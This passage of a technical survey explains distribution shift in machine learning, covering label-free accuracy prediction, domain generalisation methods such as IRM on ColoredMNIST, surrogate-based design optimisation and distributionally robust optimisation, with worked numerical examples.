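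The materials tests support this objection. In 111 of the 264, the network predicted the withheld materials at least as accurately as the familiar ones, so there was no loss of accuracy to detect. In the rest, detectors based on distance and density tended to do better when the loss was larger. Rejecting the most suspicious inputs removed more large errors than rejecting inputs at random, but achieved at most 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

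What counts as a mistake therefore depends on the alarm's purpose. Low confidence on a familiar but ambiguous picture is a false alarm if the goal is to detect new kinds of input, but a useful warning if the goal is to avoid wrong answers.

### Predicting accuracy

Some methods estimate accuracy on a batch of unlabelled inputs. One uses a confidence threshold. If a model is right on 85% of held-out inputs, the analyst finds the confidence level that 85% of those inputs exceed. If 70% of the new inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. A simpler method compares the model's average confidence on the new inputs with its average on the held-out ones.

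Another method uses agreement between models. When the accuracies of many models on old and new data lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of those models agree often lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the analyst can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, where 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one.

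| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Average confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Faces, worst group | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

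Agreement worked almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, where accuracies lie very close to a line, and failed on the tissue images, where Miller and colleagues had found no such line. An analyst without labels cannot directly check whether accuracies lie close to a line.

Spurious correlations probably explain the worst-group results. In the face training data, most blond people are women, and models learn to label blond men confidently as not blond. Models that rely on the same misleading clue also agree with one another when they are wrong. The failure disappeared when Yu and colleagues instead used a dataset of pictures in different styles, divided by category, with no strong spurious correlation.

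A high rank correlation helps someone choose among many models, but the owner of one frozen model needs to know its accuracy, which a ranking does not give.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose the umbrella shop's model predicts high demand on wet days and low demand on dry days, and is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy stays at 80% if nothing changes, but if the kiosk opens, high demand occurs on only 40% of wet days and accuracy falls to 60%. The weather is the same in both cases, so the shop has the same unlabelled data. Any method that uses only those data and the old records must give the same accuracy estimate in both cases, and that estimate will be wrong by at least 10 percentage points in one of them.

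Without any assumption about the outcomes, the same inputs are compatible with an accuracy of 100% or 0%. A larger sample, better features or a more sensitive test cannot distinguish these cases, because everything these methods use is the same in both.

Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what stayed the same, and Lipton and colleagues call the task impossible without one. In the earlier fever example, 20% of patients without fever and 80% of those with fever were infected, and 50% of all patients had a fever. Suppose the share with fever rises to 68%. If the infection rates among patients with and without fever are unchanged (covariate shift), 61% of patients are now infected. If infected and uninfected patients are each as likely to have a fever as before (label shift), 80% are infected. The fever records are consistent with both, so the clinic has to choose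 between them using what it knows about the disease.

### Delayed and sampled labels

A small labelled sample can show whether a model's accuracy has fallen, which unlabelled inputs alone cannot, however many there are. If a model is right 80% of the time, 100 randomly chosen labelled cases give an estimate of its accuracy with a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 80% from the 60% that followed the kiosk's opening. Rabanser and colleagues found that they could approximate accuracy on new data with a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as inputs.

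An analyst can label the inputs that look most typical of the new data to find out quickly whether a shift does harm, but accuracy on those inputs can differ from the overall average. To estimate overall accuracy, the analyst can sample suspicious inputs more heavily and then weight each group by its share of all inputs. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 inputs, and equal-sized labelled samples from the two groups show that the model is right on 60% of flagged inputs and 90% of the others. Overall accuracy is about 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 90 = 87%, not the unweighted average of 75%.

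If labels take three months to arrive, a change like the kiosk stays hidden for at least that long, unless the owner pays for faster measurements. Labels can also be missing for some cases, such as a bank's rejected applicants.

### Inputs chosen by an optimiser

A population test loses most of its value when an optimiser supplies the inputs, because the search is supposed to find designs unlike the training data. Detecting a new population only confirms that the search is working as intended. If individual designs are rejected for being unfamiliar, the engineer may lose the kind of discovery the search was meant to find.

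The argument from two worlds applies even if the relation between inputs and outcomes never changes. Two demand curves can match at every price from 8 to 12 euros and differ widely at 25 euros. A detector can flag 25 euros as unfamiliar, but it cannot determine which curve is correct.

Filtering an optimiser's choices is also harder than filtering ordinary inputs. Suppose a surrogate greatly overrates 100 of 10,000 designs, and a detector catches each of these independently with probability 95%. Someone who picks at random from the accepted designs would get an overrated one about 0.05% of the time, down from 1% without the detector. But about five overrated designs pass the filter, and they have the highest proxy scores of those left. An optimiser that picks the top design will choose one of them unless the detector catches all 100, which happens only 0.6% of the time.

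The search can also lead to inputs that the detector misses. Rabanser and colleagues point out that many inputs produce the same reduced set of numbers, which makes it easy to construct a shift that their tests miss. They considered such shifts very unlikely without an adversary, and did not offer the tests as a defence against worst-case attacks. Their best test did detect adversarial images in 90% of cases with 10,000 images, but those images were made to fool the classifier, not the test. Even without an adversary, an optimiser can find inputs that the detector misses if the surrogate and the detector tend to make errors on the same inputs.

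A distance score often misses a model's errors when it uses the same features as the prediction. If a network discards a property that affects a design's true value, its prediction can be wrong while its distance score stays normal. Disagreement among models that share most of their parts has a similar problem. In Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator, disagreement among the heads greatly understated the errors.

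Adding the detector's score to the search objective makes the detector less reliable, because the optimiser then selects designs that the detector wrongly rates as familiar. A detector with separate features, which the search never uses, avoids this direct selection effect. It can still miss some designs that the predictive model overrates, so an engineer needs to measure a sample of the designs that pass before relying on the detector.

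## Domain generalisation

Domain generalisation aims to make a model perform well in an environment it has never seen by training it on data from several others. For example, a developer might use labelled tissue images from four hospitals to train a classifier for a fifth. Ordinary training pools the images and minimises the average error. Specialised methods also use the record of which hospital each image came from to look for features that predict the label equally well at all four, in the hope that these features will also work at the fifth.

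Domain adaptation is a related task in which the developer also has unlabelled images from the fifth hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider domain generalisation closer to real prediction problems, where the differences between training and use are hard to foresee.

### Coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues designed the ColoredMNIST test in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), and it shows how ordinary training can fail. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes the set-up in detail. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly at most 75% of the time. Each image is also red or green, and the relation between colour and label differs between environments. The table shows how often shape and colour each give the recorded label.

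| Clue | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the pooled training data, colour predicts the correct label 85% of the time, which makes it a better guide than shape when the two disagree. A model trained in the ordinary way learns to follow colour, and its accuracy falls from 85% to 10% in the test environment. Holding out one of the two training environments for validation would not reveal the problem, because colour is more accurate than shape in both.

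### The need for an assumption

Unlabelled test images would not solve the problem either. Shape and colour point to the same label in 67.5% of the training images but only 30% of the test images, so the developer could see that something had changed, but not whether colour or shape had become misleading. Colour might now be right only 10% of the time, or it might still be right 85% of the time while shape is right only 21% of the time. Both cases produce the same mix of shapes and colours, but a model that follows shape does well in the first and badly in the second, and a model that follows colour does the opposite.

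The data are the same in both cases, as in the kiosk example, so success depends on an assumption about what the environments share. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that each specialised method assumes a different kind of invariance.

A bound that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published in 2010 shows where the assumption enters. Let err_S and err_T be a classifier's error rates on the source (training) and target data. For every classifier *f* in a given family,

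err_T(f) ≤ err_S(f) + D + e*.

The divergence, D, is the largest difference between how often any two classifiers in the family disagree on the target data and how often they disagree on the source data. The last term, e*, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

The bound follows from comparing *f* with *g*, the classifier with the lowest joint error. On the target data, *f* can be wrong only where *g* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than on the source data. On the source data, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of *f* is therefore at most its source error plus D plus the joint error of *g*.

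For a model that uses only colour in ColoredMNIST, D is zero because half the images are red in every environment, and the source error is only 15%. Predicting the label from colour gives a joint error of 15% + 90% = 105%, and reversing those predictions gives 85% + 10% = 95%, so e* is 95%. The bound is then 110%, which guarantees nothing. Unlabelled target data are enough to estimate D but not e*, which depends on the target labels.

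### Feature alignment

Many methods try to reduce the divergence by making the network's features look the same in every environment. If R_e is the average loss in environment *e*, they minimise

Σ R_e + λ × (distance between the environments' feature distributions),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version, CORAL, matches the mean and covariance of the features. Another trains a second network to guess the environment from the features, while the first network learns to make this impossible.

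Alignment does not address e*. A model that uses only colour in ColoredMNIST incurs no alignment penalty, because its features already have the same distribution in every domain.

Alignment can also remove a good feature. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the outcome Y is a cause X₁ plus noise, and an effect X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. X₁ and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, so X₁ is a reliable predictor, but alignment penalises it because its distribution differs between them. Regressing Y on both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. The predictions then depend almost entirely on X₂, and they fail if something other than Y changes it.

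Aligning features across domains also causes errors when label frequencies differ. Suppose 10% of images show a tumour at one hospital and 50% at another. If the features have the same distribution at both, any classifier based on them flags the same share of images at both, so its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 40%. Aligning the features separately for each class avoids this.

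In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) show that even perfectly aligning the features within each class leaves some risk. They bound the error in a new environment by the source error plus one term for changed label frequencies and another for changed features within each class. If a classifier misses 30% of tumours and wrongly flags 5% of healthy images, its error is 7.5% at a hospital where 10% of images show tumours and 17.5% at one where 50% do. When the features of each class are the same at both hospitals, the second term is zero and the bound for the second hospital is 21.5%.

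### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, allows the features' distribution to vary but requires their relation to the label to stay the same. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. IRM solves

minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, provided that w is the best possible classifier on Φ in every training environment.

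In ColoredMNIST, the best classifier that uses only colour gives its predicted label for a red image a probability of 80% in the first environment and 90% in the second, so no single colour classifier is best in both. The best classifier that uses only shape gives its predicted label 75% in both. Requiring one classifier to be best in every environment therefore rules out colour and allows shape.

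The full problem is hard to solve, because checking the condition means finding the best classifier in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by *w* = 1 and penalises the slope of each environment's loss with respect to *w*:

Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

IRMv1 can be applied to ColoredMNIST with label, shape and colour coded as +1 or −1 and squared error as the loss. The average product of colour and label is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. For the prediction *c* × colour, the slope is 2*c*(*c* − 0.6) in the first environment and 2*c*(*c* − 0.8) in the second. The pooled data are best fitted by *c* = 0.7, which gives slopes of 0.14 and −0.14, so the penalty is positive. The prediction 0.5 × shape has zero slope in both environments. Its loss summed over the two environments is 1.50, compared with 1.02 for 0.7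 × colour, so it has the lower IRMv1 objective only if λ is large.

### When invariance selects the wrong feature

IRM can reject colour only because the two training environments differ in how well colour predicts the label. If colour were right 90% of the time in both, it would satisfy IRM's condition and have the lower loss, however many images the developer collected. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports an experiment on another set of coloured digits, divided into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division. Converting the images to greyscale worked perfectly, but this requires knowing in advance that colour is the misleading clue.

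IRMv1 can also fail when the full condition would succeed. Suppose only 10% of labels are wrong, so that the average product of shape and label is 0.8. The prediction

0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour

then has zero slope in every environment, whatever the relation between colour and label. Its loss in the two training environments is 0.30 and 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the best prediction from shape alone, so IRMv1 prefers it. In the test environment its loss is 0.76, while that of shape alone is still 0.36. The slope only shows whether multiplying all predictions by the same factor would reduce the loss, whereas the full condition considers every classifier that uses the features.

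This mixed prediction has the same sign as shape, so an accuracy test would not detect the fault. But the scores, which an optimiser uses, are still wrong. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of IRMv1 on several versions of ColoredMNIST, most clearly where colour is the stable clue and shape is the unstable one.

The effect of an invariance condition also depends on what it requires to stay the same. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) study a training objective that rewards features that separate the classes. They add a condition, modelled on IRM, that the same solution must be optimal in every environment. They prove that a representation based only on an unstable feature can satisfy this condition and still misclassify almost every case after that feature's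 correlation with the label reverses, even if a perfectly reliable feature is available. The proof does not apply to IRM itself, whose condition concerns the prediction of the label.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether specialised methods outperform ordinary training. They tuned ordinary training carefully and compared it with the best published results on four image datasets. Its average accuracy was higher on all four, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favoured ordinary training, because on most of the datasets they used a larger network than most earlier work had.

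"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares ordinary training with eight specialised methods under the same conditions on seven datasets. The study used 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test environment, and was repeated three times, for a total of 45,900 trained networks. Ordinary training matched the specialised methods.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that a penalty can fail to help in a new environment because it competes with the training loss. It can raise the training error by more than it narrows the gap between that error and the error in the new environment. The paper proposes minimising the penalty only among models that already fit the training data as well as possible. That restriction would not help on ColoredMNIST, where a model that relies on the stable clue, shape, has a higher training error than one that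 relies on colour.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They tested 26 methods on 168 pairs of source and target datasets and trained more than 100,000 models. In 165 of the pairs, they created the shift, for example by making an object's colour predict its shape in the source data only. The other three pairs, which consisted of wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue images, had natural shifts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for networks trained from scratch and networks pretrained on ImageNet.

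| Method | Artificial shifts, from scratch | Artificial shifts, pretrained | Natural shifts, from scratch | Natural shifts, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ResNet18) | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| Data augmentation, average of four | 69.8 | 83.7 | 51.2 | 68.3 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| CausIRL-C, a feature-alignment method | 64.2 | 82.0 | 54.4 | 68.1 |
| ADA, which trains on adversarial images | 63.0 | 80.2 | 52.9 | 69.7 |

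Data augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images, for instance with different colours or crops. Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation and pretraining are highly effective and that specialised methods add little.

The results on artificial shifts support this conclusion well, but those on natural shifts are less clear. Without pretraining, augmentation did not help on the natural shifts, and only 2 of 12 specialised methods beat ordinary training, both by less than half a point. With pretraining, 9 of the 12 did, ADA by 8 points. Three datasets are too few to settle the matter. IRM may also have been at a disadvantage, because most of the tests provided a single source dataset instead of several distinct environments.

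### Pretraining as a competing explanation

Pretraining raised the accuracy of ordinary training on the artificial shifts by 19 points, far more than any specialised method did. A gain in a published comparison may therefore come from a better pretrained network rather than from the method. Pretraining also reduced augmentation's advantage on these shifts from 7.4 points to 2.2.

Pretraining also makes it harder to say which environments are unseen, as it did with ImageNet-C. A network may do well on sketches because it saw similar pictures during pretraining, even if the developer's own data contain only photographs.

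Jeon and colleagues also tested seven vision-language models, the newest from 2024, without training them on the tasks. These models averaged 82% on the artificial shifts but only 32% on the natural ones, and most did little better than guessing on the tissue images. Broad pretraining therefore did not replace training on the task. To find out whether a specialised method helps, an owner should compare it with ordinary training that starts from the same pretrained network.

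### Choosing the settings

The usual way to choose a method's settings is pooled validation, which picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out images from all the training environments. Leaving out one whole environment at a time seems more realistic because it tests the model on an environment it was not trained on.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested this idea with 64 candidate settings for each task. Zaveri used two image datasets to develop a selection rule. The rule first keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled validation results. It then picks the one with the highest accuracy on left-out environments, minus a penalty for variation between them. Zaveri then applied the rule unchanged to two new datasets with 14 test environments.

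In all 14 cases, the rule chose settings that looked more robust on the training environments than those chosen by pooled validation. Five of these choices did better in the test environment and nine did worse. The average gain was 0.1 percentage points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0), and results ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. An earlier rule of the same kind had slightly reduced accuracy on product reviews.

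Zaveri did not establish the cause, but the optimiser's curse may have contributed, since the rule picks the highest of several noisy scores. The study used one small pretrained network with very short training, and the interval includes a modest benefit. It compared ways of choosing settings, not training methods. This study and the comparison by Jeon and colleagues leave ordinary training with pooled validation as a strong but not unbeatable baseline.

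### Optimised designs as the target domain

When an optimiser searches against the model, the designs it finds can serve as the unseen environment. *Data-Driven Offline Decision-Making via Invariant Representation Learning* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2022) treats the recorded designs as the source domain and the optimised ones as the target. Its method can generate target inputs during training, unlike a developer preparing a model for a hospital whose data they don't have.

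Their surrogate *f* predicts a design's value from its features φ(x). Training alternates between two steps:

1. Adjust *f* and φ to reduce the squared error on the recorded designs plus λ times the distance between the feature distributions of the recorded and the optimised designs.
2. Move the optimised designs a small step in the direction that raises their predicted value.

If the two feature distributions match exactly, the optimised designs have the same average prediction as the recorded ones. Designs far from the data are then predicted to be mediocre, so the search is less likely to move towards them. In the umbrella shop, such a penalty would pull the predicted takings at prices near 25 euros towards the average in the records, about 800 euros if the recorded prices were evenly spread. That is still far above the true 250, but below the 912 predicted at 12 euros, so the program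 would no longer choose 25.

Qi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true value of the optimised designs. The bound is the designs' predicted value, corrected for the average error on the recorded data, minus a multiple of the feature distance and some error terms. One of these terms depends on how well any model in the family can express the true values of both the recorded and the optimised designs. This term corresponds to e* in the adaptation bound, and the recorded data are not enough to establish that it is small. The main guarantee also compares the optimised designs with the average recorded design, although an engineer wants to beat the best one.

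The method was tested on four Design-Bench tasks. The table gives the score of each method's best design, averaged over repeated runs.

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | Invariant surrogate | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.504 | 0.562 |
| Body of an ant-like robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.977 | 1.214 |
| Body of a four-legged robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 | 1.036 |
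| Controller for a hopping robot | 1.000 | 1.035 | 2.444 | 2.056 |

The invariant surrogate beat the best recorded design on every task, whereas plain gradient ascent did worse than that design on two. The surrogate had the highest score only on the hopping robot, but no single competitor was best on the other three tasks. The score of 1.214 for the ant-like robot came from a method whose results varied greatly between runs.

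Qi and colleagues chose λ for this table by measuring the true values of optimised designs, which an engineer with only a fixed dataset cannot do. They also propose a rule that needs no new measurements, which is to choose the λ with the lowest prediction error on held-out records from among the values that make the features nearly invariant. This rule performed worse than choosing λ from true values, but better than the other offline rules they tried.

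### Simulators trained on several demonstrators

Recordings for a learned simulator often come from several people or policies, called demonstrators, who visit different states and act differently. Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treat each demonstrator as a separate environment. They train the simulator with risk extrapolation (REx), which minimises

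Σ R_e + β Var(R_1, …, R_M),

where R_e is the simulator's loss on the data of demonstrator *e* and β sets how strongly training tries to equalise the losses.

ColoredMNIST shows why equal losses across training environments can help beyond those environments. Its test distribution equals eight times the first training distribution minus seven times the second, and a fixed model's error combines in the same way. A model that predicts from colour therefore has a test error of 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, while one that predicts from shape has a test error of 8 × 25% − 7 × 25% = 25%. A model with equal losses in all training environments has the same loss in any such combination of them. But a state that no demonstrator visited has probability zero in all these combinations, so the argument does not cover the unfamiliar states that a new policy may reach.

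Clark and colleagues tested REx on three simulated robots, using a novice, a mixed and an experienced group of five demonstrators for each robot. In all nine cases, REx improved the simulator's predictions for demonstrators who were not in its training data, both on average and in the worst case.

The effect on policies was less clear. The researchers trained policies with β set to 0, 5, 10 or 20 and reported the best combination of settings for each of the nine datasets. The best policy used a positive β on six datasets. This is weak evidence that a positive β helps, because three of the four values were positive and about seven datasets would be expected by chance. The best policy used a β of 20 on five datasets, compared with about two expected by chance, which is somewhat more encouraging. Each result averages only three training runs.

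Three of the six policies trained with REx had higher average returns than the best demonstrator in their data, two of them by less than 1%. On the experienced data for one robot, the best policy's return was less than a third of the best demonstrator's. When policy training started from states in recordings not used to train the simulator, no setting produced a good policy.

Clark and colleagues found that a simulator's accuracy on new demonstrators was not closely related to the returns of the policies trained in it. Singh's audit similarly found that a more accurate simulator could produce a worse policy. Demonstrators differ from one another in ways unrelated to the search for high predicted reward, so training a simulator to handle new demonstrators may not make it robust to an optimiser.

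## Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation can start from a single dataset, unlike domain generalisation, which needs training data from several environments, because the user states in advance how far reality may differ from the model. The method then picks the decision with the best worst-case result within those limits. This usually gives a slightly worse result if the model turns out to be right, but two older findings show why the trade-off can be worthwhile.

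### Optimal solutions that fail after small errors

By the 1970s, control engineers could compute the best controller for a linear system with quadratic costs. If such a controller observes the system's full state, it stays stable even when the effect of its commands differs from the model by nearly a factor of two. Usually it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and engineers call this version the LQG regulator. In *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, Doyle (1978) showed that this version has no guaranteed tolerance for model error, since some LQG regulators become unstable when the model is only slightly wrong.

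His counterexample has only two state variables. Let *m* be the actual effect of a command divided by the modelled effect, so that *m* = 1 if the model is right. Let *q* be the penalty on deviations relative to the penalty on control effort, and σ the strength of the disturbances relative to the measurement noise. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the system becomes unstable once *m* exceeds 1 + 1/(df). For q = σ = 1 this limit is 1.056, so a 6% error is enough to make the system unstable. For q = σ = 10,000 it is about 1.0001. A heavier penalty on deviations produces a more aggressive controller, which tolerates less error in the model.

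Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, found similar fragility in linear programs, which minimise a linear function under linear constraints. They studied 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection. One of them, PILOT4, has a constraint with coefficients such as −15.79081. These probably describe some technical process, and nobody could know them to seven digits. They calculated that if these coefficients are off by up to 0.1%, the optimal solution can miss the constraint by 450% of the required value. With random errors of that size, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of cases.

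The solution is so sensitive because it relies on large terms cancelling. One term contributes about −53,700, and the others offset it to leave the required 23.4. A 0.1% error in that term's coefficient changes the sum by about 54.

Small errors can also make solutions to problems other than PILOT4 infeasible. In a later survey, *Robust optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002) report that random errors of 0.01% led to violations of more than 50% in 13 of the 90 NETLIB problems. Robust solutions to the NETLIB problems had objective values almost as good as the original optima.

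### Protection against a set of values

Suppose a constraint requires Σ a_j x_j ≤ b, and each coefficient a_j may be off by up to δ_j. The constraint holds for every possible error if

Σ a_j x_j + Σ δ_j |x_j| ≤ b.

The added sum is a reserve, and it penalises large values of x_j that cancel each other out. This interval set assumes that all the errors can take their worst values at once. If the errors are independent, with standard deviations s_j, a smaller reserve of Ω √(Σ s_j² x_j²) is enough, where Ω sets the level of safety. The corresponding set of coefficients is an ellipsoid.

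For example, a budget has 100 items, each of which may be off by up to 1 euro. Covering every case in the interval set requires a reserve of 100 euros. If the errors are independent and uniform, their total has a standard deviation of 5.8 euros. A reserve of 5.24 standard deviations, or 30 euros, then leaves a risk of less than one in a million that the total error exceeds the reserve.

The 2002 survey compares both sets on a 40-ring antenna. The designer chooses a weight for each ring so that the antenna responds evenly to signals from the desired directions and as little as possible to others. The table gives the unwanted response and its range across 100 simulated antennas with random errors in their weights.

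| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum | 0.018 | 97–536 | 2,469–11,552 |
| Robust, interval set | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108–0.115 |
| Robust, ellipsoidal set | 0.065 | 0.065–0.066 | 0.066–0.071 |

The ordinary design is the best of the three in theory but useless in practice. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski built both robust designs for errors of 0.1%, but the designs also worked with errors of 2%, apart from a tiny constraint violation in the ellipsoidal design.

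### The worst distribution in a KL ball

A predictive model faces uncertainty about a whole distribution, not just a few coefficients. Distributionally robust optimisation therefore minimises the worst expected loss over an ambiguity set *B*, the set of distributions against which the method guards:

minimise over θ the maximum over q in B of E_q[ℓ(θ; x, y)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters or for a decision. A common choice for *B* is a ball that contains every distribution with KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ρ, where *p* is the training distribution and ρ the radius. The set is infinite, but the worst expected loss equals the solution of a problem with a single unknown number, its dual:

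max E_q[ℓ] = min over λ > 0 of { λρ + λ log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)] }.

To see why no distribution in the ball can exceed the right-hand side, let q_λ be the training distribution reweighted in proportion to exp(ℓ/λ). Expanding KL(q ‖ q_λ), which is never negative, gives

E_q[ℓ] ≤ λ KL(q ‖ p) + λ log E_p[exp(ℓ/λ)],

and the divergence on the right is at most ρ. The two sides are equal when *q* is q_λ itself and lies on the edge of the ball. The worst distribution is therefore the old one with more weight on the cases where the model does badly.

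Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% and the radius is 0.02 nats. The minimum is at λ = 1.74, where exp(1/λ) = 1.78, so each error receives 1.78 times the weight of a correct answer. This raises the error rate to 0.178 / (0.178 + 0.9) = 16.5%. For small radii, the increase is roughly √(2ρ × variance of the loss), which is √(2 × 0.02 × 0.09) here, or 6 percentage points. Training against a small KL ball is therefore similar to minimising the average loss plus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the loss.

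### Outcomes with no training probability

Reweighting cannot create new cases. The umbrella shop's records contain no snow, so any distribution that includes snow has an infinite KL divergence from them and lies outside the KL ball, whatever the ball's radius. The worst case within the ball therefore never exceeds 20 umbrellas, the average miss on wet days, although the forecast misses by 60 when it snows.

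A Wasserstein ball can include distributions with snowy days. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. If the shop measures the distance between days in degrees, moving 1% of its days from 2 °C to −8 °C gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 degrees. A ball with that radius therefore includes a distribution with some freezing days. If the loss changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, the worst expected loss in a ball of radius *r* around *p* is at most E_p[ℓ] + Lr.

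The ball includes new inputs, but the results there depend on the distance and the limit *L*. If sales jump when snow begins, a value of *L* based on mild days will be too small. Wasserstein problems are also harder to solve. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) notes that exact solutions usually require convexity, which neural networks lack, and that common approximations can be too cautious.

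One compromise is the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance. Its dual again has a single unknown number, and it averages over perturbed copies of each training case instead of looking for the worst copy. The copies come from a reference distribution that the user has to supply. Sun and Liu (2026) argue in *Robust Generalization with Adaptive Optimal Transport Priors for Decision-Focused Learning* that a handful of examples of a new class give a poor reference, so they build one for each new class from similar classes with plenty of data. They report better accuracy under shift than with a fixed reference.

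### Worst-group training

If the data have group labels, such as hospital or region, the ambiguity set can contain only mixtures of those groups. The worst mixture then consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Training alternates between giving more weight to the groups with the highest current loss and improving the model on the reweighted data.

Suppose ordinary training produces model A and worst-group training produces model B. Group 1 makes up 90% of the training data and group 2 makes up the other 10%.

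| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average at 90% and 10% | Average at 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 55% | 91.0% | 75.0% |
| B | 88% | 84% | 87.6% | 86.0% |

Model A is 3.4 points better than model B on data like the training data, but B is 11 points better if the groups become equally common. The models perform equally well when group 2 makes up about 19% of cases. An owner who is sure that group 2 will stay below that share should prefer A, unless she cares about that group for its own sake.

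Worst-group training has limits even when the groups are the right ones. The smallest group often determines the weights, and its loss is the noisiest to estimate. A large network may also fit every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in all groups, so reweighting has little effect without regularisation or early stopping. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same, so it doesn't cover data from a new hospital.

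### Pessimism and the choice of radius

Critics object that robust methods prepare for disasters that rarely happen. Rigter (2022), who develops such methods, acknowledges in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that they may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one. How much they sacrifice depends on the radius of the uncertainty set, which the designer has to choose.

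One reply is to derive the radius from the data. For a yes-or-no outcome and *N* records, a KL ball with a radius of about 1.92/N has roughly a 95% probability of containing the distribution that produced the records. With 100 records the radius is 0.019 nats, close to that in the classifier example. With 10,000 records it is 0.00019 nats, and an observed error rate of 10% can then rise to only about 10.6%. This method removes the arbitrariness but protects only against sampling error. The radius shrinks as records accumulate, but a future shift may be just as large however many old records there are. A radius for shift needs other evidence, such as how much conditions changed between past years, which was 0.19 nats for the shop's rainy year.

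Another reply is to give the set more structure. Making the two groups above equally common is a shift of 0.51 nats. A general KL ball of that size would allow model A's error rate to rise from 9% to 48%, because it includes distributions that put extra weight on errors anywhere. If the set allows only mixtures in which group 2 makes up at most half the cases, the worst error rate is 25%. The smaller set is less pessimistic because it assumes that only the group shares will change, and its guarantee fails if that assumption is false.

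### Generative ambiguity sets

A third approach limits the set to distributions that a generative model can produce. Wen and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data step by step. The ambiguity set contains every version of the diffusion model whose error in reconstructing the training data stays below a limit ε. Their 2026 paper extends the method to other generative models and calls it GAS-DRO. Training repeats these steps:

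1. Adjust the generative model so that it produces cases on which the predictor does badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds ε, increase the penalty on it.
2. Generate a dataset from the adjusted model.
3. Train the predictor on that dataset.

Limiting the reconstruction error limits KL(p ‖ q) instead of KL(q ‖ p), which allows *q* to include cases that *p* lacks. If the shop's records have equal shares of dry and wet days, and *q* makes 10% of days snowy and splits the rest equally, KL(q ‖ p) is infinite but KL(p ‖ q) is log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. KL(p ‖ q) would be the same if the new 10% were impossible days with absurd losses, so the limit does not keep the new cases realistic. Their realism depends on what the generative model tends to produce.

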